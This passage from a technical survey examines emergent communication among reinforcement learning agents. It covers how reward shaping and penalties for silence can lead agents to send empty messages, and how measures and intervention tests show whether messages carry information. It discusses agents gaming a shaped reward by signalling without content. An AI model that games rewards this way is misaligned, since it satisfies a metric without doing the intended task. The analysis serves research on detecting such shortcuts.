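whenever the agent moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards. An agent that gains potential by moving forwards loses it again by moving back. Over a whole episode, discounted in the usual way, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential of the final state is 0, the added rewards come to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy gets the same total from a given start, so the best policies remain the best. As *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows, any other added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the designer can assume more about the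 task.

A penalty for unsignalled action does not generally have this form. In the worked game, a designer could try to build one by assigning potential p to the state in which nobody has sent a message and 0 to every other state. Acting in silence would then lower the return by p, but so would sending a message, which also leaves the silent state, and so would waiting until the episode ended. All four policies would lose the same amount, so their order would not change. The actual penalty applies only when an agent leaves the silent state by acting rather than by sending a message.

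Because the penalty lies outside the guarantee, it can change the best policy, but it doesn't always. At q = 0.5 and q = 0.9, an informative message is best with or without the penalty. At q = 1, the penalty changes the best policy from silent action to sending a symbol that the receiver does not need.

The guarantee also holds when several agents learn together. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that potential-based rewards leave the equilibria of a game unchanged, and that any other form of added reward can change them in some games. A potential-based reward therefore cannot make empty messages profitable, but it also cannot remove an equilibrium in which the agents ignore the channel. It may still affect which equilibrium the agents learn, and *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that potential-based shaping can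 improve or worsen performance.

A newer result in *ARMS* (2026) allows more kinds of added reward. In deterministic environments, the equilibria stay the same if, for each agent and any fixed behaviour of the others, the old and new rewards rank all possible courses of events in the same order. A penalty larger than the message cost also fails this condition. Without the penalty, a right action earns more in silence (1) than after an empty message (1 − c). The penalty reverses that order by lowering the reward for the silent action to 1 − p.

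Potentials that depend on actions as well as states seem closer to what a designer of such a penalty needs, but a fully trained agent still ranks its options as if there were no penalty. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. Shaping lowers the agent's estimate for each action by that action's potential, so the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses. This cancels the effect of a potential that makes silent action look worse.

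Potential-based shaping still influences learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that when potentials depend only on states, the added reward produces the same updates as starting the agent with different estimates of future reward. The agent can correct those estimates through experience, but a fixed penalty for silence applies throughout training.

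Behboudian and colleagues propose another way to use advice that does not fit the potential form. They bias the agent's choices towards the advice early in training, then gradually reduce the bias to 0. They tested this on single agents, not on pairs learning a code. In the worked game at q = 0.9, once the penalty had faded to 0, acting silently would earn 0.8, sending an empty message 0.75 and sending an informative one 0.95. A pair that had learned only to send empty messages would then earn more by going silent again.

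## Messages that tell the partner nothing, and how to detect them

An agent that is penalized for acting without sending a message can avoid the penalty by always sending the same symbol or by sending random ones. Neither tells the receiver anything. A constant symbol is easy to spot in a log of messages. Random symbols use the whole vocabulary, so an observer has to compare them with the states to find that the two are unrelated.

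Statistics on the messages alone can mislead. Some papers measure how unpredictable the symbol is for a given input (its entropy) and treat a low value as a sign of a consistent code. But an agent that sends the same symbol for every input also has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value, even though that symbol tells the partner nothing about the input. Lowe and colleagues therefore conclude that entropy measures neither signalling nor listening.

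Messages that carry no information about the state can still affect behaviour. Under the penalty, a receiver may learn to wait until any symbol arrives and then act on its own evidence. A random symbol can even raise the reward if the task only requires both agents to choose the same action, since they can use it like a public coin toss, both taking a0 after m0 and a1 after m1.

The hardest messages to detect are those that vary with what the sender observes or does but that the receiver ignores. A log of such messages shows a real pattern, which is easy to mistake for communication.

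### Signalling without listening

Lowe and colleagues produced this case in matrix games, in which two agents act at the same time and each has a payoff table that gives its reward for every combination of actions. Both agents see both tables. The researchers added a message channel, through which one agent, chosen at random, sends a symbol and the other replies with a symbol before both act. Sending a message doesn't reduce an agent's reward, and the agents can't stay silent, so there is no penalty for acting without signalling. Unlike the teams in the earlier examples, the agents have separate rewards that partly conflict.

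The games had 2, 4 or 8 actions per agent, with 4, 6 or 10 symbols. Each agent was a small neural network with two shared layers, followed by one output layer for actions and another for messages. The researchers trained the agents for 250,000 episodes and repeated most conditions with ten seeds.

They measured signalling by speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

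SC = Σ P(a, m) log [ P(a, m) / (P(a) P(m)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of action and message, and P is how often something occurs across games. SC is 0 if the message doesn't help predict the action. With the natural logarithms used here, SC is 0.69 if two actions are equally common and the message always reveals which one will follow.

When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. In games with some common interest, they settled on a single action, which made them predictable without messages. The researchers then drew new payoffs at random for each round, and the messages began to predict the senders' actions. SC was 0.187 in the smallest games and 0.541 in the largest, compared with 0.001 and 0.016 for random messages. Other indicators showed the same pattern. In the smallest games, for example, a measure of how closely symbols match particular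 concepts was 0.408, compared with 0.137 for random messages.

However, the receivers hardly responded to the messages. The researchers changed the message in each of 1,000 test games and recorded how the receiver's action probabilities moved. Their measure of this influence was within 2 per cent of its minimum in 89.3 per cent of the games with 2 actions, 97.9 per cent of those with 4 and 99.9 per cent of those with 8. On average, it exceeded the minimum by 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000 respectively. (The excess is the figure to use because the minimum in their results is the logarithm of the number of symbols, although their printed formula gives 0 for an ignored message.) A few receivers in the smallest games may have responded slightly.

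To find out why the messages were informative at all, Lowe and colleagues changed the training. These are the resulting values of SC:

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Partner receives a random symbol instead of the message | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message policy | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

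When messages were replaced with random ones, nothing the sender wrote could reach its partner, so usefulness cannot explain the pattern. Average rewards were nearly the same with the replacement (1.42, 1.60 and 1.13) as without it (1.43, 1.63 and 1.12).

The shared layers explain this. The output layer for actions can only draw straight boundaries between inputs, so the layers before it have to learn to group inputs by the action they call for. The output layer for messages receives the same groups. Even if its weights are random, it will tend to give different symbols to different groups, and the symbols then predict the actions. This is why SC remains when the message policy isn't trained at all, and falls sharply when messages have a separate network. About a quarter of it remained in the games with 4 actions, so Lowe and colleagues slightly overstate the drop when they write that SC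 disappears completely.

The receivers had little reason to use the messages. The researchers trained small networks to predict the partner's action, and the networks did about as well without the message as with it, because the payoff tables already showed which action the partner was likely to choose. The same pattern appeared when the agents remembered the previous five rounds and learned by a different algorithm. In that setup, SC was 0.169, 0.130 and 0.269 with shared layers, and at most 0.019 with separate networks.

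Lowe and colleagues claim only that this failure could occur wherever messages and actions share layers, not that it is common. A penalty for unsignalled action could well make it more common. A sender that sends messages only to avoid the penalty gains nothing from choosing one symbol over another, so the shared layers can determine which symbol it sends. If they do, its empty messages would predict its actions as accurately as those in the matrix games did. No experiment described so far has tested this with a penalty.

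### What each measure misses

Speaker consistency also misses messages about anything other than the sender's next action. A sender that reports what it has seen and then does nothing has an SC of 0. For such cases, the natural measure is the mutual information between the message and the state s:

I(m; s) = Σ P(s, m) log [ P(s, m) / (P(s) P(m)) ]

This captures everything the message reveals about the state, but nothing about the receiver.

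Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula, with the receiver's action in place of the sender's. Lowe and colleagues show that it can fail to detect that a receiver is listening. Suppose a sender always truthfully announces its next action and the receiver always gives the best reply. If the payoffs change at random from game to game, the best reply to any given symbol is sometimes a0 and sometimes a1, so the symbol and the reply look unrelated when averaged over games.

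The causal influence of communication (CIC) avoids this by working within one game at a time. It uses the receiver's policy π_R to work out what the receiver would do after each possible message, with everything else it observes held fixed, and weights each message by its probability under the sender's policy π_S:

P(a, m) = π_R(a | o_R, m) · π_S(m | o_S)

Here a is the receiver's action, and o_R and o_S are what the receiver and the sender observe. The CIC is the mutual information between a and m under these probabilities, averaged over games.

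In a small example, suppose there are two equally likely states and both agents can see which one holds. Each takes the action that fits the state. The sender also sends the matching symbol (m0 in s0, m1 in s1) with probability 0.9 and the other symbol with probability 0.1. The receiver pays no attention to it. A matching pair of state and symbol, such as s0 with m0, then occurs with probability 0.45, and a mismatched pair with probability 0.05. Each state and each symbol occurs half the time, so with logarithms to base 2

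I(m; s) = 0.9 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits

The sender's action always fits the state, so SC is also 0.531. But for any given state, the receiver's action has the same probability after m0 as after m1. Every logarithm in the CIC is therefore log 1, so the CIC is 0.

The receiver's action also fits the state, so instantaneous coordination is 0.531 as well, even though the receiver ignores the message. In their summary of the measures, Lowe and colleagues list instantaneous coordination as sufficient evidence of listening, but this holds only if the agents share no information that could produce the same correlation.

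The CIC also has a weakness. The table below adds a receiver that sees only the message and follows it, and a sender that never makes a mistake. All values are in bits.

| Sender's accuracy | Receiver | SC and I(m; s) | Instantaneous coordination | CIC | Message effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | sees the state, ignores the message | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | sees only the message, follows it | 0.53 | 1 | 0.47 | 1 |
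| 1 | sees the state, ignores the message | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | sees only the message, follows it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a perfect sender, the CIC is 0 even if the receiver depends entirely on the message. Such a sender has only one possible message for a given state, so the formula gives every other message a weight of 0, which leaves nothing to compare. This follows from the formula as printed, and it counts against the conclusion, which Lazaridou and Baroni also report, that a high CIC is necessary for listening.

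The last column shows a remedy from Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*. Their measure, message effect, compares the receiver's behaviour after the actual message with its average behaviour after messages drawn evenly from the vocabulary. They designed it for senders that use one symbol most of the time. If a sender uses m0 99 per cent of the time and m1 otherwise, and the receiver always repeats the message, the mutual information between message and reply is only 0.08 bits. With evenly drawn messages, the receiver gets m1 half the time, which makes its dependence on the message obvious.

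In their own experiment, one agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools. They exchange symbols until one of them picks a tool, and both are rewarded if that tool is the better one for the fruit. Agents with a memory chose correctly 97.4 per cent of the time when they could exchange messages and 88.5 per cent when they could not. The message effect of the agent with the fruit on the agent with the tools was 3.0, compared with 0.11 when a fixed dummy symbol replaced every message. These agents clearly listened, and no penalty made them send messages.

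Evenly drawn messages may include symbols that the sender never uses. The receiver hasn't been trained on those symbols, so it may react to them arbitrarily. If the sender has learned to always send the same symbol to avoid a penalty, the message effect could be well above 0 even though its messages have never given the receiver any information.

Another version of the CIC, which *Emergent Language* attributes to Eccles and colleagues, handles both problems:

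CIC = H(a | τ) − H(a | τ, messages)

H is entropy and τ is the receiver's own history. The measure is how much better an observer can predict the receiver's action from that history and the messages than from the history alone. It is 1 bit for the two receivers in the table that follow the message, and 0 for the two that ignore it and for a constant symbol. It can also detect messages that take effect several steps later, which the one-step version misses. However, researchers have to train a model to predict the receiver's actions to calculate it, and the estimate will be poor if the model predicts badly.

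Lowe and colleagues also suggest checking the weights that connect incoming messages to the receiver's network. If they are all 0, the receiver can't be listening. Large weights are only weak evidence that it is listening. In the matrix games, the message weights were similar in size to the weights on the payoff tables, even though the messages had almost no effect.

### Changing the message after training

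A more direct way to test whether a receiver uses its messages is to interfere with them and see how the score changes. The simplest interference is to remove the channel, but this is also the weakest test, especially if the agents were trained with a penalty for acting without a signal.

Suppose the receiver in the earlier worked game is right 90 per cent of the time on its own evidence, and the pair has learned to avoid the penalty with one constant symbol. The receiver acts when the symbol arrives and waits when it doesn't. Ignoring the penalty and the message cost, the pair scores 0.8 per round. If an experimenter removes the channel, the receiver never acts and the score drops to 0. A pair with a perfect code would drop from 1 to 0. A drop in score therefore doesn't prove that the messages carried information about the state, since the constant symbol carried none.

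Removing the messages can mislead even if the receiver has not learned to wait. If every training episode contained messages, as the penalty encourages, the receiver's network has never processed silence as an input. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks can fail when given a different kind of input than they were trained on, so setting messages to 0 may lower the score even if the messages were useless. They recommend training a second set of agents without a channel from the start as a proper baseline.

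Researchers can also read too much into a small drop in success when messages are blanked out. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), agents were trained to coordinate on a small grid and then tested with all their messages set to 0. Success fell from 89.4 to 88.6 per cent when the agents could see the whole grid, and from 31.89 to 30.26 per cent when they could see only part of it. The paper takes the first result as confirmation that the agents actively used the messages. But the agents kept about 99 per cent of their original success rate in the first case and 95 per cent in the second. The messages may have helped a little, or the agents may have reacted to the unusual run of zeros.

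Replacing each message with a random symbol is a better test, because a message still arrives. In the worked game, the pair with the perfect code would drop from 1 to 0, since its receiver would be right only half the time. The pair with the constant symbol should stay at 0.8 if its receiver treats all symbols alike. But that receiver may never have seen the other symbols in training, and then it could fail for the same reason as in silence. Random symbols can also form sequences that no trained sender would produce.

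The strongest of these tests gives the receiver a message that the same sender sent in another episode, preferably at the same time step. The symbols keep their usual frequencies and order but lose their connection with the present state. The score cannot change for the pair with the constant symbol, because the replacement is identical to the original, but it drops to 0 for the pair with the code. Wu and Xiao applied the same idea to the feedback that agents get about their own messages, because silencing the feedback would have changed the kind of input as well as removing information.

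*Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) uses a related test on agents that have to reach their goals in a maze without colliding. It shuffles the messages among agents within an episode, so each message keeps its form but no longer belongs to the right agent. This removes less information than taking messages from another episode, since a shuffled message may still describe the current maze. The paper also notes that such tests show what trained agents rely on, not how well agents would do if they had trained without that part of the message.

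Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, state the difference between the tests in two formulas. If Y is 1 when the receiver answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, then

presence effect = average of Y with the right message − average of Y with no message

content effect = average of Y with the right message − average of Y with a message from another example

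The agents are language models that write an answer by revising a masked text in several passes. A sender condenses its internal state into four vectors and passes them to the receiver. The researchers trained this channel with supervision, so the agents did not invent a code through reward. There was also no penalty for silence. The results are useful here only to illustrate the tests.

| Task | No message | Right message | Message from another example |
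|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of facts split between the agents | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Asking the partner to look up a code | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Science questions, with one of two key facts per agent | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

On the science questions, the presence effect is 8.2 percentage points and the content effect is 34.0. The 25.8-point difference is the harm done by wrong messages compared with no messages. The replacement messages came from examples with a different answer where possible, so they mislead a receiver that relies on them. The content effect is therefore good evidence of listening, but it exaggerates how much the channel helps.

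Gazzaev and colleagues changed the fact that the sender held while leaving the receiver's input alone. In the task with the chain of facts, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4 per cent of cases and gave the answer that fitted the new fact in 72.9 per cent. This is stronger evidence that the receiver uses the message than a lower score would be, because a confused receiver would make errors but would not consistently choose the answer that the new message implies.

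*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) uses mismatched messages to test language-model agents that share their stored internal computations. It suggests that whether each message matches its example is most likely to matter in channels trained for communication. Agents trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for silence would be a good test case, since their messages may well carry no information.

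Even the strongest test, which checks whether the receiver's score drops when the messages are wrong, shows only that the receiver uses the messages, not that it needs them. A receiver may follow messages even when it could have observed the same information itself, and its score will still drop when they are wrong.

### Full reward without a shared interpretation

Agents can also pass all these tests and still use the same signals in different ways. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues studied this in *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), using a signalling game with two states and two actions. The agents take turns as sender and receiver. Only the sender sees the state, and only the receiver sees the action. Both receive a reward of 1 if the action was right and −1 if it was wrong, but neither knows in advance which action suits which state. The sender always sends a signal, so a penalty for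 silence would never apply.

Each agent keeps a running total of the rewards that followed each signal, rather than using a neural network. When it was the sender, it records the reward under the state it saw, and when it was the receiver, under the action it took. It favours the signals and actions with the highest totals. Over the first 5,000 episodes, random choices fall from 20 per cent to none.

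Kondylidis and colleagues did 1,000 runs with two agents, and the average reward after 10,000 episodes was 1.00, the maximum. Yet the sender would have taken the same action as the receiver, had it received its own signal, in only 49 per cent of episodes. The two actions matched in every episode in about 40 per cent of runs, and in no episode in about another 40 per cent. The researchers call a rewarded episode in which the actions don't match a successful misunderstanding.

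This happens because the learning rule keeps an agent's totals as a sender separate from its totals as a receiver. The pair therefore learns one code for messages from A to B and another for messages from B to A. Suppose A sends m0 for red and B has learned to respond to m0 with the action for red. B may still send m1 for red, as long as A responds correctly to m1. Every episode earns the full reward, but A would take the wrong action if it received m0. The reward doesn't link the two codes, so they should agree in about half of all runs, which is close to what the researchers found.

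The problem appears when a third agent joins. After another 10,000 episodes, the average reward over all runs was only 0.80. Runs in which the original pair shared one code recovered, while those with two codes generally did not. The newcomer keeps one set of totals for all its partners, so it can't communicate reliably with both A and B if they interpret the same two signals in opposite ways.

Three agents that all interacted from the start almost always developed one code. Their average reward was 0.99, and in 98 per cent of episodes the sender would have acted as the receiver did. After a fourth agent joined, the group's average reward recovered to 0.99. A shared code is almost inevitable with three agents. C interprets signals from A and B by the same rule, so A and B have to send in the same code. A also has to interpret B's signals correctly, so A interprets signals by the code it sends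 in.

This reasoning fails if two of the three agents never interact. In that condition, the reward reached 0.99, but senders would have chosen the same action as their receivers only half the time. When the researchers then let all three interact, the average reward dropped to 0.69 and recovered only to 0.71. Four agents in two separate groups had similar trouble.

If each agent uses its own code but understands the other's, this isn't a shortcut as long as the designer only wanted the receiver to learn the state. The message identifies the state and the receiver acts on it, so a message from the opposite state would make the receiver choose the wrong action. "Misunderstanding" is then a slightly misleading name, because the agents do understand each other.

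If the aim was a common vocabulary, this can reasonably be called a shortcut, because the agents earned the full reward without developing the shared meanings it was supposed to produce. Kondylidis and colleagues compare the result to shortcut learning, in which a model scores well for reasons that fail in new conditions. The mismatch can also cause errors before any new partner arrives. If A assumes that B interprets m0 as A does, A will conclude from the reward that the wrong action suits red.

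The first answer is better under the definition used here, which is based on whether the agents pass on the information the task was built around. The failure with new partners is real, but it is a failure to generalise, and raising or removing a penalty for silence would not affect it. Cross-play can reveal it, as can pairing an agent with a copy of itself. When Bouchacourt and Baroni paired their fruit and tool agents with copies of themselves, success fell from 97 to 67 per cent, well below the 88.5 per cent that agents with no channel reached.

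## Getting the information by a route other than the message

As the worked game showed, a receiver gains little from a message about the state if it can find out the state itself. It can watch a partner move, or feel a partner push on something they both hold. Agents can also settle on a convention that makes the information unnecessary, and in some tasks the hidden information never affects what they should do. None of the experiments below penalises silence, so they provide only indirect evidence about the penalty, by showing when a message can tell the receiver something useful.

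### Watching the partner move

In *Low-Bandwidth Communication Emerges Naturally in Multi-Agent Learning Systems*, Grupen, Lee and Selman (2020) trained simulated predators to catch a single prey and gave them no message channel. The agents move on a torus, a flat surface whose opposite edges join up, so the prey can't escape for good by running in one direction. The prey follows a fixed rule that steers it into the gap between two predators and away from any single one. At the start of training the predators are faster than the prey and can simply chase it. The experimenters then slow them to 0.6 of the prey's speed, and an uncoordinated group has almost no chance of catching it.

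At low speeds, the trained predators caught the prey far more often than predators following a hand-written strategy of surrounding it at equal distances. They also did better than predators that could not see one another, which Grupen and colleagues call the condition without communication. The researchers suggest that the successful predators communicate implicitly by adjusting their positions to each other, as wolves and dolphins do during a hunt.

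The comparison only weakly supports that reading. A predator needs to know where its teammates are to close a gap, even if they never move in order to inform it, so hiding them removes that knowledge along with any signals. The normal predators also see every agent's position and heading, so none of them has private knowledge of the world to pass on. A teammate's movement could reveal only what it will do next.

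Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, study a case in which movement clearly carries a message. A controller acts in an environment and collects reward. A watcher sees the resulting states, but not the actions, and has to recover a string of random bits that only the controller knows. The bits are unrelated to the controller's task, so the watcher can learn them only if the controller changes its behaviour to send them.

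The most that the controller can send per action is the highest value, over all its policies, of

I(X; S⁺ | S)

where S is the current state, X the action and S⁺ the next state. The expression measures how much the next state reveals about the action to a watcher that already knows the current state. If the controller always takes the one best action in each state, S determines X, and the value is 0. To send anything, the controller has to vary its action in the same state, which costs reward unless several actions are equally good.

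Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, and the watcher can always tell which one the controller took. A controller that takes the worse action 10 per cent of the time loses an average of 0.1 reward per step and can send up to 0.47 bits per step. If it takes the worse action half the time, it can send up to 1 bit per step but loses an average of 0.5. If both actions give a reward of 1, it can send up to 1 bit per step without losing any reward.

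Wu and colleagues trained a controller to send one bit every five actions in a ball-catching game with 27 states and 3 actions. Its average reward fell from 1.66 to 1.5 when the watcher made no errors, and to 1.6 when the watcher could get one bit in 10,000 wrong. In another game, they weighted the reward so heavily that the controller went back to its best policy. It then behaved the same way whatever the message was, and the watcher got half the bits wrong.

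A sender's movement is communication if the sender moves differently because the receiver is watching. The controller in the ball game does this and gives up reward for it, but there is no evidence from the pursuit experiment that the predators do. A designer could check by training a second pair in which the receiver cannot see the sender's body. If the new sender moves like the original one, the original receiver was only observing behaviour that the task required anyway. If the original sender took detours that the new one does not, those detours probably served to inform the receiver.

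An agent that takes a detour to inform its partner is communicating the information the task was built around, so the detour isn't a shortcut under the definition used here, even if the message channel stays empty. Getting the information by watching movements the partner would have made anyway is a shortcut, because the partner isn't communicating it. The difference matters less to a designer whose robots must communicate by radio when they can't see each other, since both policies would fail.

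A penalty for acting without a signal does not distinguish between these policies. The training program counts only symbols in the message channel, so a pair that communicates through movement loses p every time it acts, unless it also sends a meaningless message.

### Feeling the partner through a shared object

Chauhan and Bera built three simulated robot tasks that differ in how strongly the agents' bodies affect each other. Each task has four equally likely targets. The sender sees which one is right, but the receiver doesn't. The sender can transmit one of four symbols at every decision, 40 times a second. Each symbol carries up to 2 bits, just enough to identify the target.

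In the task without coupling, a drone sees which of four sectors contains the goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. The vehicle can sense the goal only from within 0.7 metres, and the two never touch. In the partially coupled task, two robot arms hold a bar between them by friction alone and have to lift it and bring it within 7 centimetres of the target. In the rigidly coupled task, two humanoid robots carry a box by fixed handles, so each robot's movements always constrain the other's.

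The researchers compared a silent pair of agents with pairs that used three kinds of sender. The engineered sender follows a fixed rule that gives each target its own symbol, so only the receiver has to learn. The learned sender has the same four symbols but has to develop its own code. The third sender has an unrestricted channel. They counted bits by the size of the alphabet rather than the variety of the messages, because counting by variety would make a sender that repeats one symbol look efficient. They trained 25 seeds per condition for 15 million steps each. The table gives the average share of successful episodes.

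| Condition | Bits per decision | Drone and vehicle (no coupling) | Two arms (partial) | Two humanoids (rigid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0.000 | 0.494 | 0.999 |
| Learned sender | 2 | 0.983 | 0.562 | 1.000 |
| Engineered sender | 2 | 0.999 | 0.936 | 1.000 |
| Unrestricted channel | not counted | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 |

With rigid coupling, no channel improved the score by more than 0.001 over silence, a difference well within chance. Chauhan and Bera explain that the handles transmit every pull, so a robot can already sense through its own joints what it would learn from a message. This is plausible, but the score would be the same if the receiver learned nothing about the target and gave way while its partner steered the box. In either case, the sender does not need to push in any special way to inform its partner, because its job is already to push the box towards the target.

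The researchers add that the earlier work they found on continuous robot control mostly divides one robot's joints among several agents. Those agents are as rigidly coupled as agents can be, so if messages do not help them, that is little evidence of whether agents can learn to communicate.

In the task with the arms, a receiver that could see the bar would hardly need messages. Once the sender pushed the bar towards the target, the bar's position and tilt would show the direction, and the receiver could follow. Chauhan and Bera therefore blank out 10 of the 17 numbers that the receiver gets besides the message. These 10 describe the bar's position, speed and tilt, and the partner's hand. The receiver still has a clock and can sense its own arm. Blanking the numbers stops it from inferring the direction from the bar or the partner's hand, while the bodies, the physics and the reward stay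 the same.

The researchers never ran a version with the bar visible, so they can't compare it with the blanked version to see how much that route helps. Their evidence that coupling determines the value of messages therefore comes from comparing three tasks that also differ in their robots, goals and time limits. They acknowledge both limitations. Even if they had run the missing version, the comparison would measure the value of sight more than that of coupling, because blanking the inputs changes what the receiver sees and not how strongly the arms press on each other.

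With the bar hidden, the engineered sender beat silence by 0.441. The learned sender beat it by only 0.068, which could easily be chance, and the researchers put its largest plausible advantage at 0.202. Both senders had the same four symbols, so limited bandwidth cannot explain why the learned sender did so much worse.

The result depends partly on the training method. In the same task, reinforced inter-agent learning reached 0.691, which was 0.196 above silence but 0.245 below the engineered sender. A variant of the differentiable method reached only 0.486. Giving the agents a shared estimate of future reward during training did not help either (0.531 over 11 seeds). The differences were much smaller in the drone task, where the learned sender and six alternative methods all scored between 0.930 and 0.998. The signalling and listening losses of Eccles and colleagues gave one of the lower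 scores there, 0.931.

### What to compare a channel with

The silent pairs in the drone task scored 0.000 because the vehicle had learned to stand still. It never found the goal and lost 0.004 per step for 160 steps, a total of 0.640. The score therefore doesn't show that messages are indispensable.

Yet a vehicle without messages can do better by guessing. Chauhan and Bera wrote a program that drives to the centre of one sector. The goal is never more than 0.64 metres from the centre of its sector, and the vehicle can sense it from 0.7 metres, so a correct guess always reveals it. The vehicle has no time to try a second sector. The program succeeded in 24.2 per cent of 512 episodes, about what one would expect from one guess among four sectors. The learned sender's advantage over this program is 0.740 instead of 0.983, and the researchers rightly use the lower figure.

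They describe standing still as an equilibrium that results from reward shaping. The vehicle receives 0.35 for each metre of progress towards the goal, and a wrong guess usually takes it further away. A rough calculation suggests that guessing would still bring more reward than standing still. If the vehicle starts in the middle of the four sectors, and loses as much by moving away as it gains by moving closer, driving to a random sector takes it 0.39 metres further from the goal on average, which reduces its reward by 0.14. Finding the goal about a quarter of the time adds 0.24. The silent pairs therefore probably settled on a poor policy, though it would never incur a penalty for acting without a signal.

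The arms' silent score of 0.494 also needs careful reading, because it averages very different runs. The middle half of the runs averaged only 0.368. The lowest quarter can't have averaged more than that, so the top quarter must have averaged at least 0.87 for the overall mean to reach 0.494. A pair that always took the bar to the same place would succeed only a quarter of the time, so some silent pairs must have found another way to succeed even with the bar hidden. The informed arm may have steered the bar by itself, or the other arm may have sensed its pull. The pair may also have carried the bar past several targets, since an episode counts as a success the first time the bar reaches the right one.

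The apparent value of the channel changes a great deal with the baseline:

| Task | Baseline | Baseline score | Gain from engineered sender | Gain from learned sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and vehicle | Average silent run | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Drone and vehicle | Scripted guesser | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Two arms | Always the same target (calculated) | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Two arms | Average silent run | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
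| Two arms | Top quarter of silent runs (calculated minimum) | 0.87 | 0.07 at most | none |

If the researchers had compared the arms with a simple guesser, the learned sender would have seemed to communicate fairly well. The last row is the relevant one for deciding whether the task requires a message, since that depends on the best silent score. By that standard, the task hardly requires one, and the engineered sender mainly made success more reliable from run to run. The row would be an unfair way to compare training methods, because it sets the best silent runs against average runs with a channel.

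### Starting with a trained receiver, and swapping partners

A learned sender might do badly because its channel cannot represent a useful code, because training never produces one, or because training produces one and then loses it. To distinguish these explanations, Chauhan and Bera used the warm start described in the first section, which starts the agents from the final parameters of a run with an engineered sender.

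The warm start raised success with the arms from 0.562 to 0.857. Pairs did better on 16 of the 25 seeds, worse on 2 and the same on 7. The researchers conclude that the channel can represent a good code and that further training does not destroy it, so the difficulty must be in finding one.

The warm start gives no support to the idea that the channel is inadequate, and the engineered sender had already shown that four symbols are enough. The rest of the argument is weaker, because the new runs inherited both agents' motor skills as well as the receiver's code, and their 15 million steps came on top of the 15 million in the original runs. Chauhan and Bera accept that this inflates the gain but maintain that their conclusion does not depend on it. However, the best silent pairs scored about as well as the warm-started ones, so a pair with well-trained arms might reach 0.857 while making little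 use of its messages. A warm-started run with the channel switched off would settle this, but the researchers do not report one. Replacing the messages with ones from other episodes would also help. For now, the difficulty of finding a code is the most likely explanation, but the warm start has not ruled out that better motor skills produced much of the gain.

The evidence for communication is much clearer in the task with the drone, where the researchers tried cross-play, pairing the sender from each run with the receiver from every other run (600 pairings in all). Success fell from 0.980 with the original partner to 0.144 with a new one. The drone can influence the vehicle only through messages, so changing the drone changes only the messages the vehicle receives. The drop therefore rules out a side route in this task. The score with new partners was also lower than the guesser's 0.242,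 which suggests that unfamiliar messages misled the vehicles.

Cross-play also shows that the runs do not all arrive at the same code. If the codes differed only in which symbol stood for which sector, a fixed translation between the two sets of symbols would restore the score. The researchers' best translation recovered 17 per cent of the loss, and a deliberately scrambled one recovered 9 per cent, so the codes seem to differ in content as well as in labels. Across runs, the messages carried roughly equal amounts of information about the sector and the direction in which the vehicle should steer. As with the mismatched codes in the previous section, the cross-play loss is a failure to generalise to new partners and not a shortcut.

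Stopping training early can also make a developing code look like an empty message. The learned sender used a single symbol for roughly the first 2 million steps, and a channel that looked like a failure at a score of 0.38 reached 0.98 by 13 million steps.

### Coordinating by convention

Agents can sometimes coordinate through a shared habit, without any information from each other. Two people offered a prize for naming the same number between 1 and 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points, because they stand out for reasons unrelated to the rewards. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more than 20 language models could use focal points to coordinate without exchanging messages.

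They used 28 questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham for a study published in 2010. One asks respondents to choose among five times of the week. The score for a question is

m × Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

where m is the number of options, n the number of respondents and mⱼ the number who chose option j. The sum, with its divisor, is the chance that two randomly chosen respondents gave the same answer. Random choices score about 1, and complete agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

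When told to match a partner on the Nottingham questions, people scored 2.18. Meta's Llama models scored 2.50 among themselves, and Alibaba's Qwen models 2.14. When Aharon and colleagues pooled models from different families, people clearly outscored them. Each family seems to have its own habits, which work less well with models from other families, much like the codes in cross-play. Groups that mixed people with the model GPT-oss-120B also scored 0.87 lower on these questions than groups of people alone.

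Some of the models' habits were poor. Given a list of four American states and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose the first item. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often produced a long justification and then chose the first item, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. A prompt telling the model that it and its partner were in the same city worked better. On the question about times of the week, it raised the score to 4.74, and nearly all the answers were Saturday night.

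These models did not learn together from a shared reward, so the study is only an analogy for reinforcement learning agents. Agents that train together should form a convention more easily, because each has long experience of what the other does. Their convention may look like successful communication if a message channel is also available.

A convention stays the same when the state changes between episodes, so it can fully replace a code only if the same joint action is best in every state or the agents just need to match each other.

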